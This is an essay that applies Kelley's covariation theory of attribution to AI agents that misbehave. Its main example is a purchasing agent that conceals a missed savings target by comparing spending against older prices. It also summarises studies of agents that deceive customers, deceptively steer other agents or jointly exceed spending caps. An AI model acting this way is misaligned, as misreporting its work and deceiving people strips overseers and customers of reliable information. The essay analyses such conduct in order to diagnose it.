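# Kelley's covariation model of attribution applied to misbehaving AI workers

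## Kelley's three patterns and what they are meant to show

The covariation model is a theory in social psychology about how people decide what caused someone's behaviour. The American psychologist Harold Kelley published it in 1967 and restated it in 1973. It is part of attribution theory, which studies how people explain actions and events. In Kelley's account, an observer explains a person's act by comparing it with what other people did when they faced the same thing, what this person did when facing other things, and what this person did at other times. Based on those comparisons, the observer attributes the act to the person, the thing the person was responding to, or some passing circumstance.

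Kelley had human beings in mind, but organisations now also give jobs to AI systems, and when one misbehaves, its managers face much the same choice of explanation. Suppose a manufacturer puts an AI agent in charge of buying packaging and spare parts, with a target of cutting the bill by 8 percent in a quarter. The agent cuts it by only 5 percent. In its quarterly report, it compares the spending with an older, higher set of prices, reports a saving of 8.3 percent, and does not mention the switch. When an accountant notices, one manager concludes that the agent is untrustworthy and wants it removed. Another has read the agent's instructions, which repeat the savings target eleven times and include nothing about how to report a shortfall, and thinks that almost any worker in that job would have done the same.

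The AI system behind such an agent is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. A company can run many copies of one model at once. Each running copy is called an instance, and it has the same weights as the others but its own conversation and task. One instance may be buying packaging while another answers customers' letters. Before an instance starts work, the company gives it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about what the job is, what to aim for and what to avoid. The role is the whole job, including the instructions, tools, access and targets.

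The two managers disagree about the remedy as well as the cause. If the model is at fault, the company needs to replace it or have it retrained, and should check every other job where it uses that model. If the role is at fault, a new model in the same job would probably hide the next shortfall too, so the company should rewrite the instructions, change the target or narrow what the agent can do.

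### Where the theory came from

Kelley took his question, how people explain behaviour, from the Austrian-born psychologist Fritz Heider. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, trace the idea to Heider's 1920 doctoral work on the perception of objects. A ticking watch shakes the air, which shakes the eardrum, yet people report hearing a watch rather than moving air. They work back from the sensation to the lasting object that produced it, and Heider called this attribution. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), which Kelley reviewed favourably in 1960, Heider extended the idea to the perception of people. An observer sees someone's behaviour and looks for a more stable cause, either in the person or in the surroundings. Heider thought ordinary people already had a workable theory of one another, a "commonsense psychology", that scientists could learn from. McArthur (1972),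 in *The How and What of Why*, describes Kelley's own theory as filling in the reasoning an observer might use to reach Heider's inference.

Heider cared most about the difference between intentional and unintentional behaviour, but Malle and Ickes complain that attribution research from Kelley's 1967 paper onwards dropped intention, purpose and motive. Heider also separated two questions that later researchers merged, namely why someone succeeded or failed and why someone chose to act in a certain way. The purchasing case raises both, since we can ask why the agent saved only 5 percent and why its report covered that up. Kelley's comparisons apply to either question, but they only locate the cause, for example in the actor or in the job, and never identify a motive. This is a real loss when the buyer is human, but it is partly a convenience with an AI agent, because a manager can count how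 often and where the concealment happens without first settling whether a model has intentions.

In *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction*, Cheng and Novick (1990) trace Kelley's method of inference to the "joint method of agreement and difference" of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. An investigator using the joint method collects cases in which an effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they share, then collects cases in which the effect does not occur and checks that they share only the absence of that circumstance. Mill's example was double refraction, in which certain substances split a ray of light in two. Nobody can find a substance that differs from Iceland spar, which splits light, in only one property, so the investigator cannot experiment directly and has to compare substances that split light with substances that do not.

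Under Kelley's covariation principle, which applies this to behaviour, people attribute an effect to the condition that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Mill's warning about such reasoning also applies to Kelley's principle, since one thing can regularly come before another without causing it, as day comes before night. Mill held that to be sure of a cause, an investigator has to produce it deliberately, in known surroundings, and see whether the effect follows. He doubted that his methods would get far with human minds because no one can make a mind to order and then vary its circumstances one at a time. Investigators can come much closer to doing this with an AI model.

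### The cube and the three patterns

Kelley pictured the evidence as a cube, with persons along one edge, stimuli along another, and times or modalities along the third. A stimulus, which he also called an entity, is whatever the person is responding to. A modality is a way of encountering the stimulus, such as seeing a comedian on stage or hearing him on the radio. Each cell records whether the behaviour occurred when one person met one stimulus on one occasion. The layout comes from analysis of variance, a statistical technique researchers use to work out how much of the variation in their results goes with each factor they varied. Kelley suggested that people do a rough version of this in their heads.

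McArthur gave the example that became standard, "John laughs at the comedian", and put each kind of evidence an observer might have into plain words.

- Consensus is how many other people do the same thing in the same situation. It is high if almost everyone who hears this comedian laughs at him, and low if hardly anyone does.
- Distinctiveness is how far the act is confined to one situation. It is high if John laughs at almost no other comedian, and low if he laughs at almost all of them.
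- Consistency is how regularly the same person does the same thing when the same situation recurs. It is high if John has almost always laughed at this comedian in the past, and low if he almost never has.

The labels can cause confusion because "high" sometimes means that the laughter varies and sometimes that it doesn't. Cheng and Novick point out that high consensus means the laughter hardly changes from one person to the next, which counts against explaining it by something about John. High consistency means it hardly changes from one occasion to the next, but high distinctiveness means it does change when the comedian changes.

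Kelley made definite predictions for three combinations of consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. Suppose hardly anyone else laughs at this comedian, John laughs at nearly every comedian, and he has always laughed at this one. Consensus and distinctiveness are low and consistency is high, so the observer should attribute the laughter to a disposition, meaning something lasting in John, such as a readiness to laugh. This is called a person attribution.

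Now suppose everyone laughs at this comedian, John laughs at almost no others, and he laughs at this one every time. All three patterns are high. The laughter varies with the comedian, so the observer should make a stimulus attribution and conclude that the comedian is funny.

Kelley's remaining pattern has low consensus, high distinctiveness and low consistency. Nobody else is laughing, John does not laugh at other comedians, and he has not laughed at this one before. Something temporary must have made him laugh, perhaps a remark from the next table, so the observer should make a circumstance attribution.

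That last case is less tidy than the other two because, strictly, the laughter varies with the person, the comedian and the occasion all at once. Cheng and Novick note that this makes "circumstances" ambiguous, since it can mean the occasion alone or a one-off meeting of all three. If the occasion alone were responsible, consensus should be high and both distinctiveness and consistency low. Everybody in the club would be laughing, John would be laughing at every act on the bill, and on other nights he would not laugh at this comedian. Jaspars, Hewstone and Fincham, who turned Kelley's idea into a stricter logical model in 1983, assigned that pattern to the occasion. Textbooks differ in which version they give.

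Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency can each be high or low, which makes eight combinations, and Kelley's predictions cover only three of them. One of the other five is awkward for any theory that infers causes from covariation. If everyone laughs at every comedian on every night, consensus and consistency are high, distinctiveness is low, and the laughter does not vary with anything. The laughter still has a cause, but all the cases share it, so comparing them will not reveal it.

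The three patterns also leave out most of the cube. Consensus covers other people's reactions to this comedian tonight, distinctiveness covers John's reactions to other comedians tonight, and consistency covers his reactions to this comedian on other nights. A cube of five persons, five comedians and five nights has 125 cells. One holds the event to be explained, and the patterns cover twelve more, four each. The other 112 include how the rest of the audience reacted to the other comedians, and how John reacted to those comedians last month. Cheng and Novick argue that people fill in these cells from general knowledge, and that these assumptions affect whom they blame. A manager who assumes that AI agents in other departments report honestly is filling in such cells.

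An attribution also leads to a prediction. McArthur gives the example of a guest who takes three helpings of dessert. An observer who attributes this to gluttony will expect the guest to take large helpings of other foods, while one who attributes it to the dessert will expect the guest to ask for the recipe. In the purchasing case, a company that blames the model will expect it to conceal things in its other jobs, while a company that blames the role will expect concealment from the next model that does the buying. The company can check either prediction. The parallel is rough, because what should count as the person and what as the stimulus is less obvious for an AI than for John.

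### Discounting and augmentation

An observer often sees only a single act, with no record of other people or other occasions. *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) therefore distinguishes covariation, which applies to judgments based on a series of observations, from configuration, which applies to judgments about how several possible causes combine in one event. Configuration includes two rules, discounting and augmentation. Discounting means giving a cause less weight when another plausible cause is also present. A shop assistant who smiles at customers may be a cheerful person, but the job requires smiling, so the smile is poor evidence of cheerfulness. Augmentation means giving a cause more weight when the act happens despite something in the situation that works against it. If an assistant is rude to customers in front of the manager, the rudeness is probably evidence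 of his temper, because the manager's presence should discourage it.

A calculation with made-up figures shows why both rules make sense. In this example, one model in ten has a lasting tendency to conceal failures. In a job that rewards good news and has no rule about shortfalls, 90 percent of these models hide a missed target, as do 70 percent of the others. A manager who catches an agent hiding one in that job should raise the probability that its model has the tendency from 10 percent to only 12.5 percent. In a second job, the instructions demand a plain statement of every shortfall and attach no penalty to reporting one. There, 40 percent of the models with the tendency still hide the miss, but only 2 percent of the others do, so the same act raises the probability from 10 percent to about 69 percent. The act is weak evidence in the first job because so many models without the tendency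 would also have hidden the miss. Discounting still does not clear the model there, since the tendency and the pressure could both have contributed.

Early experiments on whether people follow these rules gave inconsistent results. Anderson (1984), in *Augmentation, single causation, discounting and minimum causation in attributions*, suspected that differences in method were responsible and tested the rules within one design by asking people how certain they were of their explanations. They were most certain when the act happened despite an opposing cause, less certain when there was one cause and nothing opposing it, and least certain when a second cause could have explained the act. Kelley's account predicts this order, although certainty about a cause is not quite the same as the weight a person gives it.

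### A description of judgment or a rule for it

Kelley's model can be read as descriptive or normative. On the descriptive reading, it predicts how people's explanations will shift when they see the three patterns. McArthur ran the first large test of this prediction in 1972, and the results partly supported it. On the normative reading, the model is a rule for judging correctly, and someone who departs from it has made a mistake. Kelley encouraged both readings by comparing ordinary people to scientists and their reasoning to a respectable statistical procedure, though he conceded that everyday reasoning was a poor copy of that procedure.

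A finding can count against Kelley's model as a description of how people explain behavior without counting against it as a standard for how they should. If managers ignore the fact that every other agent in the purchasing job also hid its shortfalls, the model fails to describe those managers but may still be good advice for them. Malle and Ickes regret that most researchers after Heider treated models such as Kelley's as standards and graded ordinary people's explanations against them instead of learning from those explanations. Cheng and Novick worry that a person who seems biased may be reasoning soundly from assumptions, possibly false ones, about the rest of the cube that the experimenter never asked about. The standard may also be wrong, so before calling a judgment biased, a researcher has to know what information the judge was using and have good grounds for the rule.

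The covariation principle generally needs cases in which one candidate cause is present without the other. Suppose the manufacturer has used only this model for purchasing and has never used it for anything else. The model and the role are then always present or absent together, and the hidden shortfalls covary perfectly with both. More quarters of the same arrangement would add to the consistency of the record but would not help the two managers settle their argument. To do that, they would have to put a different model in the purchasing job or give this model different work.

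## Experiments on how people use the three patterns

Researchers can test whether people judge causes as Kelley's model describes by telling them about an act, adding information on consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and asking what caused the act. McArthur did this with male undergraduates at Yale. Sixty-four of them each read about 16 acts, four each of emotions (Sue is afraid of the dog), accomplishments (George translates the sentence incorrectly), opinions (Bill thinks his teacher is unfair) and actions (Jack gives a large sum to a car-safety fund). Three sentences followed each act, one for each pattern, and every student saw each of the eight combinations of high and low twice. A control group of 23 other students read only the acts. Both groups said whether something about the person, the stimulus, the circumstances or some combination of these had probably caused each act.

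In the clearest cases, the students' choices matched Kelley's predictions. When consensus and distinctiveness were low and consistency was high, students chose the person as the cause 86 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent among the controls. When all three were high, they chose the stimulus 61 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent among the controls. In all four combinations with low consistency, they chose the circumstances more often than the controls, who did so 10 percent of the time.

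The patterns did not carry equal weight, though. McArthur calculated how much of the variation in the answers went with each of them.

| Explanation chosen | Consensus | Distinctiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.3% | 21.7% | 15.8% |
| Stimulus | 5.2% | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| Circumstances | 0.3% | 7.6% | 41.4% |
| All explanations together | 2.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

Consensus comes last in every row. This fits poorly with the covariation principle, because the most direct way to find out whether John causes the laughter is to see whether other people laugh too. The students relied far more on whether John laughs at other comedians.

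The effects of the patterns also depended on one another. Low consensus raised person attributions only when distinctiveness was low as well, and both had less effect when consistency was low. Students given mixed evidence were more likely to choose the person and the stimulus as joint causes. In McArthur's example, Ralph always trips over Joan's feet when they dance. If nobody else trips over Joan's feet and Ralph trips over no other partner's, the cause is the pairing. If everyone trips over Joan's feet and Ralph trips over everyone's, both are clumsy. Students chose joint causes 35 percent of the time for each of these combinations, compared with 23 percent among the controls.

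The controls, who were not given the three sentences, relied on the kind of act. They tended to attribute accomplishments and actions to the person, and were more likely to attribute emotions and opinions to the stimulus. The kind of act accounted for 57 percent of the variation in the controls' person attributions, but less than 1 percent among the informed students. These figures come from separate analyses with different factors, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Most workplace misconduct consists of actions, so an observer with no further information will tend to attribute it to whoever did it.

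McArthur also asked for forecasts, such as whether Sue would be afraid of a cat. Averaged over the eight combinations of information, the forecasts correlated closely with the attributions (0.87). In individual answers, the correlation between choosing the person as the cause and expecting the same behaviour towards something else was only 0.28. A manager who blames a worker may therefore not have thought through what that implies for the worker's other jobs.

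### The dispute over consensus

McArthur suggested that observers already guess what they would have done themselves, which gives them one piece of consensus information, so hearing about other people adds less. She also suspected that people generalise more readily from one thing to another than from one person to another. In three of her 16 acts the stimulus was a person, and consensus and distinctiveness each raised stimulus attributions from 8 to 26 percent. In the other acts, distinctiveness raised them from 3 to 35 percent and consensus only from 7 to 19 percent. Three acts are too few to confirm her suspicion. If McArthur is right, an editor who wants a rejected author to blame the manuscript should mention how few manuscripts she rejects rather than how many other editors turned this one down.

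Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida made a stronger claim in 1975. They described two earlier experiments to students. Participants in one had accepted electric shocks, and participants in the other had overheard a stranger who seemed to be having a seizure. Some students also learned how most of the participants had behaved. Knowing this made no detectable difference to how they explained one participant's behavior.

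Gary Wells and John Harvey replied in 1977 that readers might have doubted whether those participants were typical. When Wells and Harvey told readers that the sample was representative, consensus did affect the explanations. Such doubt would be reasonable, because a dozen people behaving the same way is poor evidence about the situation if all of them were unusual. McArthur had noticed the same problem with her own phrase "almost everyone", whose meaning depends on who those people are. Borgida published an answer in 1978, but by then other researchers were trying to find out when people use consensus.

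Researchers found several conditions under which consensus affects people's judgments more. Feldman, Higgins and colleagues (1976), in *Use of consensus information in causal attributions*, showed 60 undergraduates videotapes of someone choosing a favourite item, after which four other people agreed or disagreed with the choice. Consensus affected the viewers' judgments more when they could not see the items themselves. Wright, Christie and Luus (1990), in *Does group discussion facilitate the use of consensus information*, gave people seven minutes before they made a judgment. Some discussed the case in a group, some thought about it alone and some read other people's answers. Consensus affected only those who had discussed the case.

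*Social risk and attribution*, a later test of Kelley's model, found that people departed most from the model's predictions when an attribution, or the information behind it, could have social consequences. Attributions made in a workplace misconduct inquiry can have such consequences, so managers may follow the model less closely than students filling in a questionnaire.

People can also take account of consensus information and still blame the person. Windschitl and Wells (1997), in *Behavioral Consensus Information Affects People's Inferences about Population Traits*, varied consensus in two scenarios with 84 participants. It had no effect on the traits participants saw in the person described, but a robust effect on the traits they assumed in the average member of the population. A reader told that most bystanders failed to help can conclude either that helping was difficult or that most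 people are callous, and a reader who draws the second conclusion will still see this bystander as callous. Windschitl and Wells point out that such a reader has neither neglected consensus nor broken the rules of probability. A manager who learns that every purchasing agent hid its shortfalls might likewise decide that AI agents in general are dishonest. The agents' conduct in other jobs would be better evidence about this than a longer list of purchasing agents that hid shortfalls.

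### The pull towards the person

When McArthur's students had the three sentences, they chose the person more often than the stimulus for all 16 acts, even though she had balanced the information. The controls did so for ten of the 16. Some of those acts were unusual, such as giving a large sum to a car-safety fund, and it is natural to explain them by the person. But the controls also chose the person 35 times and the stimulus only three times when explaining Sue's fear, George's bad translation, Ralph's stumble and a man's putting a safety sticker on his car. McArthur called this preference for the person a bias, because she saw no reason to think that the world contains more fearful people than fierce dogs. The psychologist Lee Ross later named the general tendency the "fundamental attribution error".

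It is hard to show that these answers were mistakes, because nobody knows why Sue was afraid. If most people are calm around most dogs, a reader who knows only that Sue was frightened has some reason to guess that she is timid. Comparing McArthur's clear cases is more telling. Students chose the person 86 percent of the time when the evidence pointed to the person, and the stimulus 61 percent of the time when it pointed to the stimulus. Jaspars, Hewstone and Fincham counted only 33 percent for the circumstances when the evidence pointed to the circumstances.

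The answer form may have contributed. McArthur printed the single causes as options and left students to write out any combination. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) compares studies that did this, in which 35 and 37 percent of answers named combinations, with studies that printed every combination as an option, in which 48 and 61 percent did. A person who thinks that Sue is timid and the dog is fierce may tick "Sue" because that is easier than writing out both causes.

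The pull also appears in some studies but not others. One experiment by Hilton and Jaspars found a preference for the stimulus. Friedrich Försterling's participants rated person, stimulus and time almost equally (8.2, 8.0 and 8.5 out of 10) when each was the clear cause.

A related hypothesis is that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by disposition. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, cite a meta-analysis of 173 studies that found an average effect close to zero, although textbooks treat the hypothesis as well established. The predicted difference did appear for negative events, and it reversed for positive ones. A hidden shortfall is a negative event, so people investigating one may still favor dispositional explanations despite the near-zero average.

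### Cheng and Novick fill in the cube

Cheng and Novick suspected that the apparent biases came from people's assumptions about the undescribed cells of the cube. They tested this by describing every cell.

Their participants were 91 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who each worked through four of 15 problems. The problems concerned invented customs in an imaginary land, so that students could not answer from memory. In one problem, Beth said the morning prayer on a certain occasion. Everyone else said it too, and nobody said any other prayer on that occasion. On all other occasions everyone said all the prayers.

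Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency are all high here, so by Kelley's rule the cause is the morning prayer. But saying the morning prayer is normal in this land, and the unusual event that needs explaining is people dropping every other prayer on this one occasion. Of the 25 students who worked on this problem, 84 percent chose the combination of the prayer and the occasion as the cause, and none chose the prayer alone.

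Two more problems had the same three high patterns but differed in the rest of the cube. In one, the act always occurred with a certain stimulus and never without it, and 67 percent of students named the stimulus alone. In the other, one person did the act only with a certain stimulus while everybody else did it with every stimulus, and 76 percent named the combination of that person and that stimulus.

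These shifts count against an earlier proposal by Kelley and two colleagues. Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975), in *A closer examination of causal inference*, assumed that people expect information to come in three standard sets, one for each kind of cause, and match whatever they hear against those sets. If people did only that, they should have given the same answers to all three problems.

Cheng and Novick had compared how often the act occurred with and without each factor to calculate which answers the full information supported. On the nine problems for which Kelley's three patterns would give a fairly definite answer, an average of 61 percent of students gave only answers that the calculation allowed. The rest included people who named a correct cause but added an unnecessary one.

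The preference for the person disappeared. In the three problems with a single clear cause, 75 percent of students named the person when it was the person, 80 percent named the stimulus when it was the stimulus, and 85 percent named the occasion when it was the occasion. Over all 15 problems, the figures for person, stimulus and occasion were 31, 27 and 38 percent, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Consensus also had about as much effect as distinctiveness. In the nine problems that Cheng and Novick used for this comparison, consensus accounted for 31 percent of the variation in person attributions, and distinctiveness accounted for 33 percent of the variation in stimulus attributions.

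That 31 percent is not directly comparable to McArthur's 6 percent, because Cheng and Novick redefined consensus to mean whether this person differed from other people across most stimuli and occasions, while McArthur's sentences covered a single stimulus. Their result shows that people can use differences between persons when they have full information about them. It does not show how well people do with the single sentence McArthur supplied, or with the incomplete information a manager usually has.

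A second experiment, with 72 students, tested the stricter model of Jaspars, Hewstone and Fincham, which counts something as a cause only if the effect always occurs with it and never without it. In nine of the 12 problems, no factor met that condition, so students who reasoned this way should have said that there was no special cause. Cheng and Novick offered half the students that option. Those students chose it in only 7.6 percent of their answers, and no more often in the nine problems where the strict model called for it. People evidently accept something as a cause even when the effect can also occur without it.

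Cheng and Novick chose the three dimensions and gave participants all the facts, so the experiment could not show whether people would look for those facts or consider those dimensions unprompted. They also left to later work the question of what people assume when part of the cube is missing. They explain McArthur's results by suggesting that her students filled the gaps with assumptions favouring the person. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Even if it is right, a manager who reasons correctly from a wrong guess about the other departments will still retrain the wrong model.

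### Looking for what is abnormal

Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people explain an event by what is abnormal about it. They borrowed the idea from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who asked why we say that a faulty rail caused a derailment when the train would also have stayed on the track if it had been slower or lighter. Trains normally run at that speed and weight without accident, so people treat both as background and name the rail as the cause.

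Their best evidence came from cases of high consensus, low distinctiveness and high consistency, where strict covariation finds no cause. Hilton recounts that students learned that Ralph trips over Linda, everyone trips over Linda and Ralph trips over everyone. They concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. When students got the same combination for Sally buying something at a supermarket, they answered that nothing was special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion.

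The three patterns are identical for the supermarket and the dancing, so the difference must come from what the students already knew. Most people buy something on most visits to most supermarkets, while most dancers do not trip over most partners. Hilton later argued that this knowledge fills the missing part of the cube, which is how other people behave with other stimuli. Once that part is filled in, buying does not vary across shoppers or supermarkets, but tripping is more common when Ralph or Linda is dancing, so both of them stand out.

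Put that way, Hilton and Slugoski's account is close to Cheng and Novick's, who treat it as a special case of covariation in which the effect is rare. They tested it with problems in which the effect was common, such as the one about prayers. On their reading, the account should predict no cause there, yet most students agreed on one. A defender could answer that the occasion was abnormal, since everyone dropped the other prayers. Hilton and Slugoski had not defined abnormality precisely enough to settle this, and Cheng and Novick had to supply their own definition before they could test the account.

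The point still holds that a question about causes usually contains a comparison, even if nobody states it. One manager may be asking why this agent hid a shortfall when an honest agent would have reported it. Another may be asking why the agent hid this shortfall when it reports late deliveries accurately. They can give different answers without disagreeing about any fact. People judging a worker also tend to overlook conditions that never change. If every buyer in the company has always worked under the same savings target, an investigator is likely to overlook the target and look for something peculiar about the buyer.

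Hilton distinguishes explaining an event from judging a person's disposition, which helps with the puzzle of consensus. Suppose Paul helps Linda today, most people help Linda, Paul helps most people, and Paul has hardly ever helped Linda before. Something about today explains why he helped her, yet Paul still seems helpful because he helps most other people. The two tasks therefore call for different evidence. When Hilton asked people only about dispositions, low distinctiveness led them to see a trait in the person, and consensus made no difference. McArthur's students may have been partly judging dispositions when they were asked to explain an event. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a company can attribute one false report to an unusual week and still have reason to worry about the worker who wrote it.

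### Reasons and causes

Bertram Malle raises a more basic objection in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* (2003). He points out that psychologists use "attribution" both for inferring a trait and for explaining behaviour, and argues that Kelley's model is a poor account of explaining. When people explain something done on purpose, they usually give the person's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the person based the decision to act.

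Malle and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentences "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well." In the first, she considered what she wanted and chose to study. In the second, the same desire made her nervous, and she need not have been aware of the connection. A scheme that classifies both explanations as "person" does not record this difference.

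Reasons are also hard to classify as either person or situation causes. Knobe and Malle (2002) ask how to classify the explanation that a man ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. The bear is part of the situation and the thought belongs to the man, but the explanation does not refer to any lasting trait. Sometimes the classification would depend only on the wording. "She went to the café because they have the best cappuccino" sounds like a fact about the café, and "because she thinks they have the best cappuccino" sounds like a fact about her, although both give the same reason.

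People do sometimes explain an action by what led to the person's reasons. If someone says that Kim did not vote because she is lazy, they mean that laziness was part of the background that led to her decision, not that she thought "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote". Malle calls such background factors the causal history of reasons. Both these factors and the things a reason mentions can lie in the person or in the surroundings. For unintended behaviour, such as tripping or being afraid, he accepts that people cite ordinary causes, much as attribution theory supposes.

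This is a strong criticism of Kelley's model as a description of how people explain behaviour. A student in McArthur's experiment who thought that Jack gave money because he believed cars were unsafe could not say so, and had to choose between Jack, the fund and the circumstances. The evidence for the alternative also has limits. Korman and Malle acknowledge in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?* (2016) that research on reasons had concentrated on ordinary behaviour, where familiar social scripts supply the likely beliefs and desires. Those scripts are less helpful for explaining misconduct, which often surprises people.

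The objection matters less when the model is used as a rule for judging. Suppose a human buyer reports a saving against last year's higher prices because he wants to look successful. That is his reason, but we can still ask why he acted on it. If every buyer with the same target does the same, and those buyers report honestly in jobs without a target, the target probably makes the reason so persuasive. If only this buyer does it, and he does it in every job, the company has grounds to worry about him.

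But two buyers can look the same on all three patterns and have different reasons. One may use the old prices to hide a shortfall, while the other believes they are the correct baseline. The second buyer needs to be told which price list to use, and treating him as a cheat would be unjust and useless. Investigators could tell the two apart by checking a quarter when the old prices make the saving look smaller. The honest buyer will still use them, and the other will probably switch. Investigators can run the same check on an AI buyer. But they would not get the idea from consensus, distinctiveness or consistency, because they have to think of both reasons before they know which quarters to examine.

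## Applying the patterns to one AI model in many roles

To predict how a human buyer would behave in another job, a manager has to fill the unseen cells of Kelley's cube with references and guesswork. With an AI model, the manager can often produce the missing evidence by giving the same model a different job, giving the same job to a different model, or running one afternoon's work fifty times. The manager first has to decide what counts as the person, the stimulus and the occasion (John, the comedian and the night in the human example).

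The natural choice is to treat the model as the person, the role as the stimulus and a single run as the occasion. The model's weights stay the same from one job to the next, and the model is what the company would retrain or replace. An instance corresponds less well to John because it lasts only as long as its conversation. If two instances of one model have the same instructions and task, their outputs differ only by chance. A hundred such instances hiding a shortfall would therefore be evidence of consistency, like John laughing on a hundred nights, while evidence of consensus would have to come from a different model.

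| Pattern | Question about the purchasing agent | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | How often does this model hide the shortfall when it gets the same job again? | The run | Model and role |
| Distinctiveness | Does this model report failures honestly in other jobs? | The role | Model |
| Consensus | Do other models hide the shortfall in this job? | The model | Role |

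A company that has used only one model in one job cannot fill in the last two rows. *ANIMASK* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models that play characters in simulated stories, where a model's behaviour reflects both the character its instructions assign and its own tendencies. Its remedy is to replace the model while keeping the story world and characters fixed, which amounts to collecting consensus information.

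The company also has to choose how finely to divide its roles. It can treat purchasing as one stimulus, or treat the quarterly savings report and the weekly delivery report as two. The finer division is more useful if the agent misstates savings but reports deliveries accurately, because the company may then need to rewrite the instructions for only one report.

### Reruns as a measure of consistency

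Consistency is hard to measure in people because a situation never repeats exactly. John has already heard the comedian's jokes, and a buyer whose last report caused trouble will write the next one more carefully. A new instance of a model has no memory of earlier runs unless the company gives it a record of them. The company can restore the files, prices and messages as they were on the morning of the report and run the model again.

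The model may still do something different. It writes in small pieces, computing a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely pieces come up. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking things up in several steps. Depending on the model, ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists variation in how computers carry out the calculations as another reason for such differences.

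Consistency is therefore a rate, and a few reruns give a poor estimate of it. If a model hides the shortfall in 60 percent of runs, there is a 35 percent chance that three reruns will show it doing so once or not at all. The manager might then dismiss the original report as a fluke. An overall average can also hide variation on particular tasks. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of 876 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that starts the random draws. The model refused 83 percent of the time overall, but for 32 percent of the requests it did not always make the same choice among refusing, complying and partly complying.

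Mehta uses a standard mathematical bound to show how far an observed rate may be from the true one. After *k* independent runs, the two differ by no more than the following amount with at least 95 percent confidence:

√(ln 40 / 2*k*)

This comes to 43 percentage points after ten runs and 30 after twenty. A manager who wants to be within 10 points of the true rate needs 185 runs. The bound holds for any true rate, so it is wider than necessary in most cases. The usual approximation requires about 100 runs for the same precision.

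Both calculations assume one run does not affect the next. Mehta points out that this assumption fails if the agents use a tool that keeps a record of earlier runs, such as a shared database they can alter. It also fails if a manager treats four quarterly reports from one long-running instance as four separate occasions. The instance reads its spring report before it writes the summer one, so a false figure in spring may lead to another in summer, and four false reports could all stem from one unlucky draw.

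A model's weights do not change on their own, but a company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider changes it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, a test of deception in AI agents, warn that such changes may prevent others from reproducing their exact results. If concealment rises from 10 to 40 percent after an unannounced update, the manager may think that one worker has become erratic when a new worker has in effect replaced it. Some providers offer dated versions of a model, which avoids the problem while those versions remain available. Otherwise, the company can rerun a fixed set of old cases every week and look for a sudden change in the results.

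Kelley's third dimension also included modality, so consistency, as McArthur explains it, covers whether the response occurs however the thing appears. For an AI worker, this means putting the same job in different words. A manager can paraphrase the purchasing instructions or reorder the paragraphs and see whether the concealment persists.

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) measured how often agents gathered information by reading, talking or testing. The story around the task accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the agent's assigned persona did. Agents tended to follow the habits of the field in the story, such as consulting people in a medical setting, and this hurt their performance more often than not. A model could therefore behave the same way in a hundred reruns of one prompt and quite differently when the task is set in another story.

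A change of wording may also change the job. In the game in *Four Bridges* (2026), one informed agent can steer others towards a dangerous room. When the instructions added that the room was permanently fatal, Claude Opus 5 acted deceptively in 76 percent of runs, down from all of them, while every other model stayed within ten points of its usual rate. The addition gives information about the stakes, so it is more than a paraphrase. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) keeps the files, tools and rules identical and changes only the prompt, which either orders the agent to achieve a result or says that a good result matters, and an employee would regard those as different assignments.

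A company can treat a reworded prompt as a test of consistency if the duties, stakes and rewards stay the same, and as a new role if any of them changes. People disagree about whether a prompt is part of the situation or partly a feature of the worker, but the company can apply this rule without settling that.

### Changing the role and changing the model

To measure distinctiveness, the company gives the model other jobs and counts how often it hides failures there. These need to be jobs at which the model sometimes fails, because a clean record in a department where it never misses a target is no evidence that it reports missed targets honestly.

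Moving an agent to a new department usually changes its colleagues too, and they can have a large effect on its behavior. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes simulations in which agents running on different models comment on posts. When two models took part, an agent's own model accounted for 10.2 percent of the variation in commenting, while its own model and its partner's together accounted for 27.8 percent. If a purchasing agent behaves better after a transfer, the reason may be the agent it now works with.

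Sometimes the team is the only sensible actor to put in the cube. *EAIR* (2026) tested teams of agents that paid compensation to customers. A team could spend $40 a quarter, and an agent could approve up to $20 without asking anyone. Teams exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 trials, and in 47 of these, several agents made payments that were each within the agent's own limit. An investigator looking for the agent that broke the rule would find that each had permission for what it did.

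To check consensus, the company keeps the job the same and changes the model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with KnownLieBench, a test that puts 18 models in the same eight customer-service jobs, with the same cases and tools. The employer would gain by denying customers something it owes them or, in one job, by collecting a debt they do not owe. The instructions mention this interest but do not tell the agent to lie. GPT-5.5 made false claims in none of the scored cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in about 53 percent.

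A comparison like this could mistake ignorance for dishonesty, since a model that misreads the refund policy will also tell customers false things. KnownLieBench therefore first asks each model what the customer is entitled to, without mentioning the employer's interest, and counts only the cases the model answers correctly. A company comparing purchasing agents needs a similar check. It could ask each model which price list the rules require before seeing which one the model uses in its report.

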